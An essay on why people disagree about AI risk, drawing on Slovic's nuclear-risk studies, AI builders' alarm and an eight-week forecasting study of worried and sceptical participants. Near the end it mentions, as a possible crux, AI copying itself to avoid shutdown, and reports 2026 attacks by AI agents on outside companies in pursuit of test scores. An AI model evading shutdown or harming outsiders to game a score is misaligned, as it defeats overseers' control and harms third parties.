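The public has been more worried than experts about a technology before. In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, while members of a business and professional club put it eighth. Fifteen specialists in risk assessment put it twentieth. The specialists ranked surgery, X-rays and swimming higher than the other groups did.

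*Rating the Risks*, one of the team's accounts of this work, found that the experts' ratings closely followed how many people each activity killed in a year, and nuclear power had killed very few. Laypeople were thinking about the worst case. When asked to imagine a disastrous year, almost 40 percent of them expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any given year.

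Laypeople also rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality the researchers asked about. They thought its risks were involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and dreadful. These qualities predicted the laypeople's rankings very well but did not predict the experts' rankings.

AI has many of the same qualities, which helps explain why most Americans can be concerned about human survival while LEAP's public panel gives fairly low odds of even a moderate disaster. People are responding to how terrible and uncontrollable the outcome would be as well as to how likely it is. This is not simply a mistake, because a one in a million chance of losing a city is more serious than the same chance of losing a swimmer.

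Slovic's experts judged risk by counting deaths, which works poorly for AI. The method is sensible for swimming, which kills people every year, but it would give a risk of zero for any disaster that has never happened. AI experts therefore can't settle their disagreement by checking past deaths, as Slovic's experts could for most of his list. Those who rely on past experience find little to fear, though arguments about future systems may give others much more reason to worry.

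### Why some builders are alarmed

Slovic's experts assessed nuclear power but did not build it, so their views can't show how builders feel about the risk. Builders usually defend their industry, so the alarm among some AI builders is unusual, though it has precedents. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they understood the dangers. Like AI builders, they were working on something new that had no accident record. Research resumed under safety rules, and the epidemics that some people feared did not follow.

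AI developers have a reason to worry that most engineers lack, because they cannot calculate what a model will do, whereas a reactor designer can largely predict how a reactor will behave. Progress can add to this worry, since a more capable model may be harder to supervise, while a better reactor is usually safer. Optimism about AI can therefore both attract people to a laboratory and increase their fear of the technology.

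Another possible cause is that some AI companies draw their staff from people who were already worried about the risk. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, and the company attracts people with the same concerns. If this selection explains the alarm, staff should have held these views before they joined, as Amodei did in 2013, and the level of concern should vary with whom a company hires. Jacob Coxon's impression that colleagues at Anthropic took the stakes more seriously than those at OpenAI is consistent with this. Selection would make alarm inside a company weaker evidence of danger, because the staff would have been worried whatever they saw there. It is a weaker explanation for people who changed their minds late in their careers, such as Geoffrey Hinton.

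The wider AI industry seems to select for people who are enthusiastic about the technology. In a Bryson Gillette survey of 2,000 adults, people who worked in AI were more likely to support unrestricted development than any other group singled out, although there can't have been many of them in the sample.

Lab staff whose salary and shares depend on frontier models have a strong reason to believe that building them is acceptable, so pay should make them calmer about the risk. Any alarm they express is therefore more persuasive, leaving aside the commercial motives for dramatic warnings. But pay may also make it easier for alarmed staff to accept that if their company stopped, a less careful one would take its place. Testing this would require asking the same people about risk before they joined a company and again after their shares had become valuable, and no such study seems to exist.

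### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagree about AI risk mainly because they have not heard each other's reasons. If so, a long and serious discussion should bring them together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the worried participants, all of them specialists in relevant fields. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

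The two groups spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The researchers asked them to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many of those who changed their estimates said the project's arguments were not the reason.

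Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments was not the main reason they disagreed about the risk. They also largely agreed on how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically important mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent.

The worried group expected AI to far surpass people in every important respect much sooner than the sceptics did, and thought AI systems were more likely to develop goals that could lead to human extinction. The sceptics thought killing every human being would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and were more confident that society would respond to the danger in time. The median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and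 2450 among the sceptics.

The groups' long-term forecasts were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the precedent that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones, as it was for large mammals on most continents after humans appeared.

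The groups also disagreed about how far to trust a long argument. If a catastrophe requires five independent things to happen, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance that all five happen is only about 33 percent. A chain of plausible steps can therefore lead to an unlikely conclusion, which is partly why the sceptics distrusted arguments about AI risk. But the worried group's summary of its own position began with the claim that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". If survival requires five independent safeguards to work, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance of survival is also about 33 percent. The calculation doesn't show which outcome depends on the long chain. According to a reader who compared the summaries on the Effective Altruism Forum, the sceptics' account of the worried group's case left this point out.

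The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to this question was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

The low figure follows partly from the sceptics' starting point. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12 percent and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an alarming finding. Her present estimate has to equal the average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Even if a reassuring result would lower her estimate to zero, an alarming one could raise it only to 1.2 percent, since 10 percent of 1.2 is 0.12. Only a result she considered very improbable could bring her close to the worried group.

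The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The 2026 attacks by AI agents on outside companies are demonstrations of a kind, although the agents were pursuing test scores and their operators were able to stop them. A follow-up with the same 22 people would show whether the attacks were enough to change the sceptics' minds.

Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Following peers is reasonable when they have expertise or evidence that one lacks. But lab staff, academics and superforecasters mostly talk to people like themselves, and if each person waits for the others to change their minds first, a whole circle can keep a mistaken view for years.
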